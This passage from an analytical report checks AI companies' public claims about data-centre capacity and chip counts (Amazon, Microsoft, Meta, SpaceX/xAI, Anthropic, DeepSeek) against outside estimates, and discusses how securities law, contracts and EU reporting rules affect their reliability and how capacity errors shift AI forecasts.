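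Anthropic confirmed the million in April 2026, when it wrote that it was using "over one million Trainium2 chips". Epoch AI's figures for the two campuses imply about 1.4 million by then, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement because "over one million" is only a minimum. However, Amazon had reported the same number, 1.4 million Trainium2s, for all its customers in February. Either Amazon had installed many more by April, or Epoch AI's spring estimate for New Carlisle is somewhat high.

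In the same announcement, Anthropic expected "nearly 1GW total" of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to start operating before the end of 2026. "Total" could mean everything Anthropic would then be renting from Amazon, or only what Amazon would add. The first reading would have made the promise almost meaningless, because New Carlisle alone already had about 0.9 gigawatts of IT power in March, based on Epoch AI's efficiency figure. The second reading is more sensible, and the promise looks achievable. Epoch AI's timeline, which is partly a projection, shows New Carlisle and two sites in Mississippi adding roughly 0.8 gigawatts between March and November, if the new chips are about as efficient as Trainium2.

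### Gigawatts added in a year

The largest cloud companies seldom publish how much capacity they have, but they often announce how much they have added. Amazon reported in October 2025 that it had added 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in 12 months. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said this was more than any other cloud provider had added, according to Computer Weekly, and promised at least one more gigawatt before the end of the year. In a letter published by Amazon, Jassy later said the company had added 3.9 gigawatts in the whole of 2025.

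These statements are at least consistent with each other. The two 12-month periods overlap for nine months, so Amazon must have added about 0.1 gigawatts more in the last quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2024. If it added the one gigawatt it promised for the last quarter of 2025, it had added about 0.9 a year earlier, which is close to its quarterly average for the period.

Checking them from outside is much harder. The New Carlisle and Madison County campuses both opened in 2025, and their 0.9 gigawatts of IT power come to about 1.1 gigawatts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 28% of the 3.9 gigawatts. Even if Amazon had installed all 1.4 million of its Trainium2s that year, they would account for less than 40%. The rest could be Nvidia GPUs, ordinary cloud servers or buildings that weren't yet full. Jassy told investors that the capacity "consists of power, datacentre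 and chips", which suggests working computers, but he didn't say how much of it was for AI.

Microsoft's figures have the same problem. CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2025* quotes Nadella as telling investors in July 2025 that Microsoft had added more than two gigawatts of capacity in a year and was growing faster than its competitors. Three months later, Amazon claimed to have added nearly twice as much. The two claims may not conflict, because they cover periods a quarter apart and neither company defined capacity, but they can't both be used to rank the companies.

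Nadella has since given quarterly figures. In January 2026, he said Microsoft had added nearly one gigawatt of "total capacity" from October to December 2025 (Microsoft, 2026). In July 2026, he reported another gigawatt for the quarter that had just ended, according to a later Microsoft transcript.

The sites in Epoch AI's database again provide a minimum. In late 2025 Microsoft opened the first part of its Fairwater site near Atlanta and a smaller site in Texas. If both use GB200s, they have about 0.36 gigawatts of IT power, or 0.43 gigawatts of facility power, which is less than half of what Nadella reported. For the spring of 2026, the first building at Fairwater in Wisconsin and an expansion near Atlanta add up to about 0.8 gigawatts of facility power, most of the gigawatt he reported, although Epoch AI's dates are too imprecise to show that both opened within the quarter. Both of Nadella's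 figures are plausible, but figures twice as high would be too, because Microsoft also builds many data centres that Epoch AI doesn't track.

In October 2026 Jassy switched units, telling investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. A year's worth would need about 2 gigawatts of IT power if they were all Trainium2s and about 5 if they were all GB300s. The rate is still useful for judging other claims. For example, Musk's December plan to double Colossus 2 in 30 days would require SpaceX to install GPUs at one site two to three times as fast as Amazon installs AI chips worldwide.

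### Meta's gigawatt at Prometheus

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced an AI data centre in Ohio called Prometheus that was "coming online in '26", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). He attributed the gigawatt figure to SemiAnalysis, although many people remember the announcement as his own promise of a gigawatt in 2026. TechRadar's *Meta unveils new plans for multi-gigawatt datacenter clusters the size of Manhattan* quotes him as writing that SemiAnalysis had "just reported" that Meta was on track to be the first lab with a supercluster of more than one gigawatt. SemiAnalysis had described Prometheus that month as a one-gigawatt training cluster.

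Zuckerberg's claim relied on SemiAnalysis, so the perfect agreement between the two is not evidence that the claim is right. The same problem can easily arise when an outside estimate relies on a company's announcement.

Meta's Prometheus data center came online earlier than Zuckerberg had promised. Epoch AI estimates that it was running with 92,000 H100-equivalents by October 14, 2025, and 760,000 by late May 2026. It briefly had more computing capacity than any other site in Epoch's database.

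Meta's Prometheus site had probably not reached a gigawatt of facility power by early November 2026. It isn't among the three sites that Epoch AI names as having the most IT power, and the third of these, Stargate Abilene, has 824 megawatts. If Prometheus has less than that and a peak PUE of 1.2, its facility power is below 990 megawatts. Meta could still pass a gigawatt by the end of the year, and may already have done so if the site's PUE is slightly higher.

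But Meta won't be the first to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's efficiency figure for Trainium2 implies that Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 1.1 gigawatts of facility power by March 23, 2026. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt between April and June. If these estimates are right, Musk was also wrong in January to call Colossus 2 the first gigawatt cluster, because New Carlisle overtook it before it reached that size.

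#### How the outside forecasts did

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites, including Prometheus, to exceed one gigawatt of facility power during 2026. Readers can check all five forecasts against its later records.

| Site | Month forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | Between February 9 and March 23 |
| Colossus 2 | February | Between April 6 and June 15 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March ("borderline") | Probably not by early November |
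| Prometheus | May | Probably not by early November |
| Stargate Abilene | July | About November 1 |

All five of Epoch AI's forecasts were too early, by between about a week and more than seven months. This pattern is unlikely to be chance. Epoch AI habitually uses the earliest possible dates, and its forecasts relied partly on completion dates in permits, which developers tend to miss.

Forecasts by companies and outsiders therefore have much the same weakness. Outsiders have a clearer advantage in estimating what a site can do now, because they can look at it.

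### Contracts for sites nobody has named

AI companies that rent computing power from others increasingly report the amount they have contracted for. As of October 2026, Anthropic had contracts for 15 gigawatts, more than ten times its estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) traced only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of this to specific data centres. The range is wide because some agreements don't make clear how much of a site Anthropic will get.

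The remaining 5.4 to 9.1 gigawatts may be real, because a cloud company can commit to supplying capacity years ahead and decide later where to put it. Until it chooses a site, outsiders can't check the capacity against satellite images or permits. People also tend to overstate the figure when they repeat it, because they take "contracted" to mean "under construction".

CoreWeave avoids this problem by reporting contracted and active power separately. At the end of September 2025, it had about 2.9 gigawatts contracted and about 0.59 gigawatts active. A journalist who presented the contracted figure as working capacity would have overstated that capacity about fivefold.

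### Figures that are too low or missing

Most suspicion falls on companies that might be exaggerating, but some have reasons to say less than they could.

In early 2025 several American executives and commentators accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of hiding the size of its computing resources. DeepSeek had reported in its technical report on V3 that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the Hopper generation, some 24 times as many. Both figures could be right, because the estimate covers all the GPUs the two firms could use for research, serving customers and trading, not only those used to train V3.

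DeepSeek never published a total for its chips, so there was no figure for outside estimates to contradict. It had good reason not to publish one, because US export rules restricted which Nvidia chips a Chinese company could buy, and a full inventory might have caused trouble for its suppliers. The public could fairly complain that DeepSeek withheld the total, but withholding it doesn't show that DeepSeek made a false statement.

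Google probably owns more AI computing capacity than any other company, but it also withholds the most and doesn't publish how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI estimates that they came to 3.73 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.07 to 4.55 million. The top of that interval is 1.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.75 times for OpenAI, which did publish its gigawatts. The missing TPU count hinders outside estimates less than one might expect, because Google's payments to its chip designer show up in another company's accounts.

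Outsiders know much less about who uses the chips. Google has disclosed that about half of its computing capacity for machine learning went to its cloud business in 2025. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses part of each half. Epoch AI uses scattered clues to estimate DeepMind's share at 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million, and says its assumptions involve "significant guesswork". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, although Google as a whole had far more.

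Satellite images don't help much with checking Google's total either. The Google sites in Epoch AI's database add up to about 940,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million that Epoch AI estimates Google had in operation. The rest are presumably in older or smaller data centres, which the database mostly leaves out. The site data therefore couldn't rule out a total of two million H100-equivalents, or one of five million.

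### The cases together

The ratio in this table is the company's figure divided by the outside estimate. An estimate marked "at least" covers only the sites outsiders know about, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio.

| Statement | Speaker and date | What it measures | Outside estimate | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 | Friar, January 2026 | Probably IT power, in use | 0.8 GW, from spending | 0.8 | Agrees |
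| OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 | Friar, January 2026 | Probably IT power, in use | 1.8 GW, from spending | 1.1 | Agrees |
| Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 | OpenAI memo, 2026 | Undefined, in use | At least 0.9 GW of IT power | – | Untestable |
| Project Rainier has nearly 500,000 Trainium2s | Amazon, October 2025 | Chips installed, sites not named | 460,000 at one campus, 780,000 at two | 1.1 or 0.6 | Differs by definition |
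| Claude will run on over 1 million Trainium2s by the end of 2025 | Amazon, October 2025 | Chips in use, forecast | 1.04 million at two campuses | 1.0 | Agrees |
| Anthropic uses over 1 million Trainium2s | Anthropic, April 2026 | Chips in use, minimum | 1.4 million at two campuses | 0.7 or more | Agrees |
| Amazon's cloud business added 3.9 GW in 2025 | Jassy, 2026 | Power capacity, not only for AI | At least 1.1 GW of facility power | – | Untestable |
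| Microsoft added nearly 1 GW in October–December 2025 | Nadella, January 2026 | "Total capacity" | At least 0.4 GW of facility power | – | Untestable |
| Microsoft added 1 GW in April–June 2026 | Nadella, July 2026 | Undefined capacity | About 0.8 GW at two known sites | – | Untestable |
| Prometheus will come online in 2026 | Zuckerberg, July 2025 | First operation, forecast | Running by October 2025 | – | Agrees |
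| Meta will be the first lab with a cluster over 1 GW | Zuckerberg, citing SemiAnalysis, July 2025 | Undefined, forecast | Under 0.99 GW of facility power in November 2026 | – | Contradicted |
| Anthropic has 15 GW | Press report, October 2026 | Contracted | 5.9–9.6 GW tied to sites | 1.6–2.5 | Differs by definition |
| DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Chips used for one model | 50,000 GPUs in total | 0.04 | Differs by definition |

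Only one of the 13 statements is contradicted, a forecast that Zuckerberg took from an outside analyst. None of the others is like Musk's January post, which named a site, said it was already operating and gave a capacity about three times too high. Where company figures and outside estimates differ greatly, they measure different things.

The table omits three cases because either the outside estimate or the company's figure is missing. This report has no outside estimate to compare with CoreWeave's figure for active power or Jassy's rate of one chip every 14 seconds, although suitable estimates may exist. It has no company figure for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A chip count from Huawei could be checked against this estimate only if Huawei also gave the chip model,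 because AI chips vary so much in speed.

### Why the table gives no error rate

One of these 13 company statements is wrong, but that rate can't be applied to company statements in general because the 13 weren't chosen at random. Most are well known because they were unusually large, came from a famous executive or started an argument. Colossus 2 attracted attention because Epoch AI publicly disagreed with Musk. Oracle's figure for Stargate Abilene was within 2% of the outside estimate, so there was no dispute to report. A collection of well-known claims will therefore contain a larger share of wrong figures than company statements as a whole.

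Other problems with the sample make companies' figures look more reliable than they are. Outside estimates often rely partly on the company's own statements. Epoch AI's October figure for New Carlisle is equivalent to 460,000 chips, suspiciously close to the "nearly half a million" that Amazon announced that month, and Epoch AI prefers to work from chip counts when it has them. If Epoch AI used Amazon's number, the agreement is no evidence that the number was right. Companies can also avoid being contradicted by being vague. Outsiders can't refute Amazon's and Microsoft's gigawatt figures because they don't know what the figures include.

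Between one and five (38%) of the 13 statements could be false, depending on how many of the four untestable ones are true. The statements also aren't independent. Four of the 13 concern Trainium chips or Amazon's campuses, so a single mistake about how many chips those buildings hold could change several rows at once.

To calculate a fair error rate, someone would need to list the statements before anyone checked them, such as every capacity figure that the largest AI and cloud companies gave on earnings calls in a particular year. They would then have to estimate each quantity without using the company's number. This is already possible for single sites with visible cooling equipment. For a company like Microsoft, it would also mean mapping hundreds of ordinary data centres, because the company's gigawatt figures include them.

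## Which company figures deserve more trust, and what errors do to AI forecasts

Readers can't work out an error rate from well-known claims, so they have to judge a new figure some other way. A common approach is to ask what would happen to the speaker if the figure were wrong.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes figures more accurate

AI companies gain from overstating their capacity because a large number attracts investors, customers and staff. US securities law penalizes companies for false numbers in a prospectus, but hardly anyone polices what executives post online. A capacity figure in a prospectus should therefore be more reliable than one in a post from the same company.

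The claim about prospectuses is the best supported. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement (roughly, one a reasonable investor would care about) in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They don't have to prove intent to deceive, and the company has almost no defence if the statement was false. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have a reason to ask how the company counted its GPUs, even if they had no part in building the data centre.

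Rule 10b-5, under a 1934 law, bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities, in posts as well as filings. But investors who sue have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it lost them money. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Elon Musk over posts saying he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. He and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle, although a jury later rejected shareholders' claims over the same episode.

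When Musk claimed a gigawatt for Colossus 2 in January 2026, he faced less legal risk than he had at Tesla, because xAI had no publicly traded shares whose price could fall when the claim proved wrong. SpaceX bought xAI the next month and sold shares to the public in June, which makes Musk's later posts about the site riskier for him. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), filed with the SEC during the offering, includes a publicity video that the company had posted on X.

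The Colossus figures are consistent with this argument. In January, Musk claimed a gigawatt for one site, but the June prospectus gave a gigawatt for two sites together.

In another case, though, SpaceX's prospectus gave investors a more flattering picture of a deal than Elon Musk's later post did. The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk then posted that the deal was "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation", according to National Technology News' *Elon Musk tweet ‘undermines’ claims by SpaceX in IPO prospectus*. Six months at the full rate come to $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. The prospectus wasn't false, because SpaceX had disclosed the right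 to cancel.

### What a company can safely put in a filing

The threat of a lawsuit only disciplines statements that someone could prove false, and companies have several ways to avoid making one.

The simplest source of error is a vague unit. SpaceX's prospectus gives its total as 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power", a term its glossary doesn't define. If the term means server power, the sites need 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts of facility power at the usual ratios of facility to server power. If it means facility power, the servers use only 0.6 to 0.7 gigawatts. The chip counts elsewhere in the prospectus make server power the far more likely meaning, but a company that published only the total could defend either reading. The term "nameplate compute", used on the August earnings call, was ambiguous in the same way.

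Listed companies have had special legal protection for their forecasts since 1995. Investors who sue over a forecast generally lose if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, though courts often reach a similar result when the prospectus contains specific warnings. It does cover earnings calls, such as the one in August when SpaceX executives said they expected "to end this year with over 2 gigawatts of compute" (SpaceX, 2026). If the year ended at 1.8 gigawatts, shareholders would find it hard to sue. The 1.4 gigawatts that SpaceX reported for June isn't protected in this way, because it describes the past.

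Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over boasts that are too vague for an investor to rely on, and they are lenient about statements of belief. SpaceX wrote that it runs "what we believe to be the largest AI training data center clusters on Earth". In Epoch AI's table of large sites, Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents four days before SpaceX filed that sentence. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 560,000 at its last entry before the filing, and Colossus 1 had 280,000. Neither SpaceX site was the largest on its own, but together they had 840,000, and Colossus 2 probably took the lead within weeks. To win a case, an investor would more or less have to show that SpaceX didn't believe its own sentence. SpaceX also warned that its statements on market position were "inherently uncertain and imprecise".

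A company can also leave a figure out of its public filings. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that the research firm PitchBook saw an earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus. In that draft, SpaceX put the cost of building the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. In the public version, the company said only that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

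Outsiders who knew what SpaceX had spent on construction could have used the deleted figure to estimate how many megawatts it had built. SpaceX hasn't explained the deletion. It may have wanted to keep the number from competitors, or its lawyers may have doubted that they could defend it. If the lawyers had it removed, the law worked roughly as the argument predicts, making the remaining figures more accurate, but it also left fewer figures to check.

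PitchBook's own use of the number shows why the definition matters. It calculated that Anthropic's payments would cover SpaceX's investment in under a month. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the 430 megawatts of the first two clusters cost about $1.2 billion to build, or about one monthly payment. But that can't include the GPUs. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the computers would add $13 billion, and the payback would take about 11 months. This estimate is rough because most of the GPUs Anthropic rents are at Colossus 1. SpaceX's finance chief, Johnsen, claimed a payback of "less than one year" in August, but Bavto points out that he didn't specify which costs he was counting.

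The figures in a single prospectus can differ a lot in reliability. The counts of named GPU models at named clusters deserve the most trust, because a former employee or a supplier's invoice could expose a false one. The 1.0 gigawatt total deserves somewhat less trust, and the phrase "gigawatt-scale" deserves very little.

### The lawsuits so far

The closest thing to a lawsuit over capacity claims is a suit that an investor, Raymond Masaitis, filed against CoreWeave and three of its executives in federal court in New Jersey on January 12, 2026 (*Raymond Masaitis v. CoreWeave, Inc*, 2026). He accuses the company of promising more data centre capacity than it could deliver, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026).

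The dispute is mostly about delays. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast and blamed a developer that was behind schedule. Its chief executive said the next day that the problem might affect several data centres, and the shares fell 16%. The D&O Diary's *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) recounts a December report in the Wall Street Journal that the developer had begun warning of delays nine months before CoreWeave told investors. Masaitis alleges that CoreWeave overstated its ability to meet demand and understated the risk of relying on a single supplier. He is suing under Rule 10b-5, so he would have to prove that CoreWeave misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and those warnings are probably his best evidence.

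The case is at an early stage. *CoreWeave, Inc. (NASDAQ: CRWV) Securities Fraud Class Action*, a page by Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors, describes an action with the same allegations and period but a different case number. Investors applied to lead that action on March 13, 2026. In July the firm still listed it as ongoing, with no ruling on whether CoreWeave had misled anyone.

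Nobody in this case accuses CoreWeave of miscounting the megawatts it already had. Other recent lawsuits have even less to do with how companies count their existing capacity. The D&O Diary mentions one against Fermi, an AI energy and infrastructure company, for allegedly overstating its prospects. *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Michigan pension fund is suing Microsoft for allegedly hiding slower growth at its cloud business and rising AI costs.

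These lawsuits followed sharp falls in share prices, as such suits typically do, because shareholders have to show a loss and lawyers look for large ones. A false capacity figure that never affects the share price will probably never reach a court, so companies have a good deal of room to exaggerate moderately. The lack of a judgment against an AI company over its megawatt figures is therefore weak evidence that those figures are accurate.

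### Reasons to give a low number

The argument also depends on companies wanting to look big. They want this when talking to investors, but a company applying for an air permit would rather report few turbines, and one facing worried neighbours would rather report low water and power use.

SpaceX has both kinds of audience. It advertises its gigawatts to shareholders while the NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center sue over 27 of the gas turbines in Mississippi that power Colossus 2. Bavto reports their argument that trailer-mounted turbines running continuously in one place need a permit before construction. The US Justice Department has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing national and energy security. The dispute shows that disclosing turbines can hurt SpaceX, but not that SpaceX has given a regulator a number that was too low.

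Figures given to officials aren't always too low, though. Load requests in Texas, for example, have been inflated. Whether a figure is likely to be too high or too low depends on what the official can do with it.

Rivals and foreign governments can be a reason for silence too, as DeepSeek's unpublished chip count suggests.

A company's opposite incentives can help outsiders check its figures. The number of GPUs it tells investors it runs has to be physically compatible with the number of turbines it tells a mayor it needs. At Colossus 1 in April 2025, the two numbers were barely compatible, and only if the grid was delivering its full 150 megawatts.

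### What a paying customer can reveal

Rental contracts are some of the best evidence about capacity, because a customer who pays for GPUs will notice if they aren't there. The Anthropic deal is the most informative contract so far.

Anthropic first announced only the 220,000-plus GPUs at Colossus 1 (Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). SpaceX's revised prospectus, as quoted in robonomics' investment newsletter *SpaceX*, listed about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Subtracting the 230,000 GPUs that analysts count at Colossus 1 leaves about 95,000 at Colossus 2.

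The prices support this split. Anthropic's $15 billion a year works out to $5.27 per GPU per hour. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $11.46 per GPU per hour. The difference makes sense if Google is renting only new Blackwell GPUs and Anthropic mostly older ones. If Anthropic pays Google's rate for its 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, it pays about $2.70 an hour for each GPU at Colossus 1, a plausible rate for H100s on a long contract. If SpaceX had inflated the number of GPUs in either contract, the prices would probably not be this consistent.

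Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs have a server power of about 480 megawatts, calculated with the same constants as SpaceX's other clusters. The contract accounts for roughly half of the gigawatt that SpaceX claimed in June. The other half may also exist, but no outside customer had confirmed it by then.

Payment is better evidence of delivery than a contract, which is only a promise. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that a single unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, brought SpaceX about $1.52 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Two months at the full rate would have been $2.5 billion, but the contract set a reduced fee for May and June while capacity was growing. So SpaceX seems to have delivered a large part of the GPUs by the end of June. We can't calculate the exact number from this revenue because accounting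 rules can spread revenue over time.

A forecaster who assumes that Anthropic will have the GPUs from its SpaceX deal until 2029 is relying on a contract that either company can end early. Under the terms in SpaceX's earlier prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), either company could cancel on 90 days' notice from the start. In the revised version, that right begins only after the first three months.

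Analysts can also easily mix up annual and total values. Robonomics made this mistake when it estimated that Reflection AI, which is paying SpaceX $150 million a month, was getting 140 to 250 megawatts. It divided the contract's total value, $6.3 billion over three and a half years, by SpaceX's revenue per gigawatt for one year. Using one year's payments of $1.8 billion gives about 40 to 70 megawatts.

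Customers have motives too. Anthropic announced the deal while developers were complaining about its usage limits, and it relaxed some of those limits the same day, so it had good reason to mention a large number. Even an accurate GPU count doesn't show how heavily the GPUs are used. theinnovationattorney complains in *SpaceX's IPO* that SpaceX disclosed no utilisation rate for its gigawatt, and infers from the deal that much of it had been underused. That seems likely, since SpaceX could rent out an entire data centre to a competitor at short notice.

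### Estimates that share a source

Agreement between a company and an outside analyst is reassuring only if the analyst didn't start from the company's number, and often the analyst did. For example, Epoch AI's April figure for Colossus 2 is SpaceX's own 430 megawatts multiplied by 1.14, so comparing the two does little to check SpaceX's figure.

Companies also use data from outside analysts. SpaceX lists two SemiAnalysis publications, a report by the International Energy Agency and dozens of other documents as sources of industry data for its prospectus. The list doesn't show which figures came from which source, so an investor who checks an industry number in the prospectus against SemiAnalysis may be checking it against the source it came from.

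If two analysts each have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale narrows that 80% margin to a factor of about 1.27. If the second analyst only rescaled the first one's number, the margin stays at 1.4, however closely the two agree.

Analysts who reuse a company's number can also repeat an error in it. Robonomics took Colossus 2's "current" capacity to be 550,000 GPUs, the number Musk had posted in 2025, and concluded that Anthropic and Google were renting about 40% of the site. SpaceX's prospectus lists 220,000 GPUs in its first two clusters there and at least another 220,000 in the next phase. By those counts, the 205,000 GPUs the two companies were renting made up between 47% and 93% of the site, depending on how much of the next phase was ready.

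Asking which of two estimates would change if the company had lied helps show whether they are independent. A false GPU count would change any estimate calculated from it, but not the number of chillers visible in a satellite image. Epoch AI's June figure for Colossus 2 looks reliable mainly because the group also checked it against the cooling equipment and the turbines.

### Laws that require reporting

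A law could spare outsiders much of this work by requiring every owner to report the same quantities in the same units. The European Union has gone furthest toward this. Its 2024 regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database, according to CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*.

Operators report each site's name, location, owner, type, total energy use, IT equipment energy use, water use and renewable power use. The total and IT energy figures would be enough to calculate a site's PUE and average IT power. Operators must also report the capacity of their computing equipment, but only for equipment installed after June 6, 2024 (EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*), which includes most AI hardware now in use.

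Almost none of this is published site by site. The public gets totals and averages, which an outsider can't use to check one company's claim. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), written by lawyers at Covington, describes safeguards that keep sensitive information confidential. A copy of the article distributed by Public (2024) lists the published figures, which include the number of data centres in each size class and their average PUE.

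Compliance was poor at first. The Uptime Institute (2024) reported that most member states weren't enforcing the first deadlines because they hadn't issued the identification numbers operators needed to report. Operators could also leave out 2023 data they had no system to collect. It is unclear how many operators comply now.

The European Commission argues that it can't measure the sector's energy use and environmental impact unless operators are more open, and cites a projection that data centres' consumption will more than double by 2030. As a next step, the European Commission (2026) has drafted a proposal for electronic labels that would rate data centres using the reported data, partly to help customers choose between them, but an efficiency rating doesn't reveal a site's size.

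The industry's objections are mainly about who holds the information. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association, pointed out that the owner of a shared data centre doesn't control its tenants' computers. It asked for more time and clear rules on how tenants' data should be passed on and protected. The concern about confidentiality is fair for chips, since an inventory would show a rival exactly what a tenant can do. It is much less convincing for a site's total power, which anyone with a good satellite image can already estimate.

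Publishing each site's power after a delay would address most of these concerns. The largest site's capacity doubles about every seven months, so a year-old figure would be about 30% of the current leader's capacity and of limited use to a competitor. A delayed figure would still have settled the dispute over Colossus 2.

Even full publication in Europe would do little to help check the claims that forecasters care about most, because few of the largest AI sites are there. The only EU site in Epoch AI's table, at Sines in Portugal, had 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, about 4% of what Prometheus had the following month. In the US, the survey that the EIA proposed in November would also keep individual answers confidential, so neither system would let the public check an individual company's figures.

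### How far an error moves a forecast

Suppose capacity doubles every *D* months, and a company overstates its capacity by a factor of *f*. The false figure will become true once capacity has grown by that factor, so the error can be expressed as time:

error in time = *D* × log₂(*f*)

The largest site has a doubling time of seven months, so a 1.4-fold error equals about 3 months of growth and a 4.2-fold error about 14 months. The table also includes two other trends. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fourfold a year, doubling every 6 months, and the world's total AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, doubling every 8.7 months.

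| Error | Example | Largest training runs | Largest site | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14-fold | Confusing server power with IT power | 1.1 months | 1.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 1.4-fold | Epoch AI's usual margin for one site | 2.9 months | 3.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 2-fold | Counting each GPU as two | 6 months | 7 months | 8.7 months |
| 4.2-fold | One gigawatt instead of 239 megawatts | 12 months | 14 months | 18 months |

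The doubling time has to match the thing being forecast. On the table's figures, Musk's January claim was 14 months ahead of the truth, which is the error for someone who used the post to work out where the industry's largest site stood on its long-run trend. Colossus 2 itself grew faster than that trend. Its IT power quadrupled between January and June, doubling every two and a half months. With that doubling time, the formula gives an error of about five months, which matches the little over five months the site took to reach a gigawatt of IT power after the claim.

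#### Errors in the growth rate

If a company overstates every figure by the same factor, its growth rate is still right, and forecasts based on its figures are off by the same amount of time however far ahead they extend. An error in only one figure does more damage because it distorts the growth rate. OpenAI's stated capacity tripled in 2025, but its spending suggests growth of about 2.3-fold, so the stated 2024 figure may have been about a quarter too low. Another tenfold increase would take 25 months at the higher rate and 33 at the lower one, and this eight-month gap widens in longer forecasts.

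Trends based on record highs are especially vulnerable to inflated figures, because each new record is the highest figure anyone has accepted. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 470,000 at New Carlisle in December 2025, doubling every seven months. Colossus 2 had about 280,000 in January 2026, too few for a record. An analyst who accepted Musk's claim of a gigawatt would have counted 4.2 times as many, or about 1.2 million, which would have been a new record. The doubling time from the same starting point would then have dropped to 4.6 months, which implies sixfold growth over a year instead of 3.3-fold.

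#### One site and the whole industry

The same mistake has little effect on a world total. If a site makes up a share *s* of the total and its figure is too high by a factor of *f*, the total is too high by a factor of 1 + *s*(*f* − 1). Colossus 2's 280,000 H100-equivalents were 1.4% of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025, so a 4.2-fold error there would raise the total by 4.5%, or about 17 days of growth. Epoch AI's total wouldn't change even by that much, because Epoch calculates it from chip sales and doesn't use posts about individual buildings.

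Clerical errors are just as harmless at this scale. For example, one row in Epoch AI's table of sites is labelled as a test and repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site. Adding up every row therefore counts about 140,000 H100-equivalents twice, which is less than 1% of the world's total.

Small errors matter if they are all in the same direction, because adding more sites doesn't cancel them. If the errors are independent, the total for 96 equal-sized sites, each with Epoch AI's usual margin, would probably be within 4% of the truth. The real margin is wider because a few very large sites make up much of the total.

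Even a 1.4-fold error in today's capacity is small next to the other unknowns in forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Forecasters who date human-level AI by the compute it might need have to guess that amount, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error shifts the date by about 20 months. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of when AI will manage month-long tasks moved by four years when they used OpenAI's projected spending, which implies slower growth in compute. Whether growth will continue therefore matters more to these forecasts than whether a particular site has 700 or 1,000 megawatts. The exact size of one site matters most for predicting the next record training run, since a company may want to do that run in one place.
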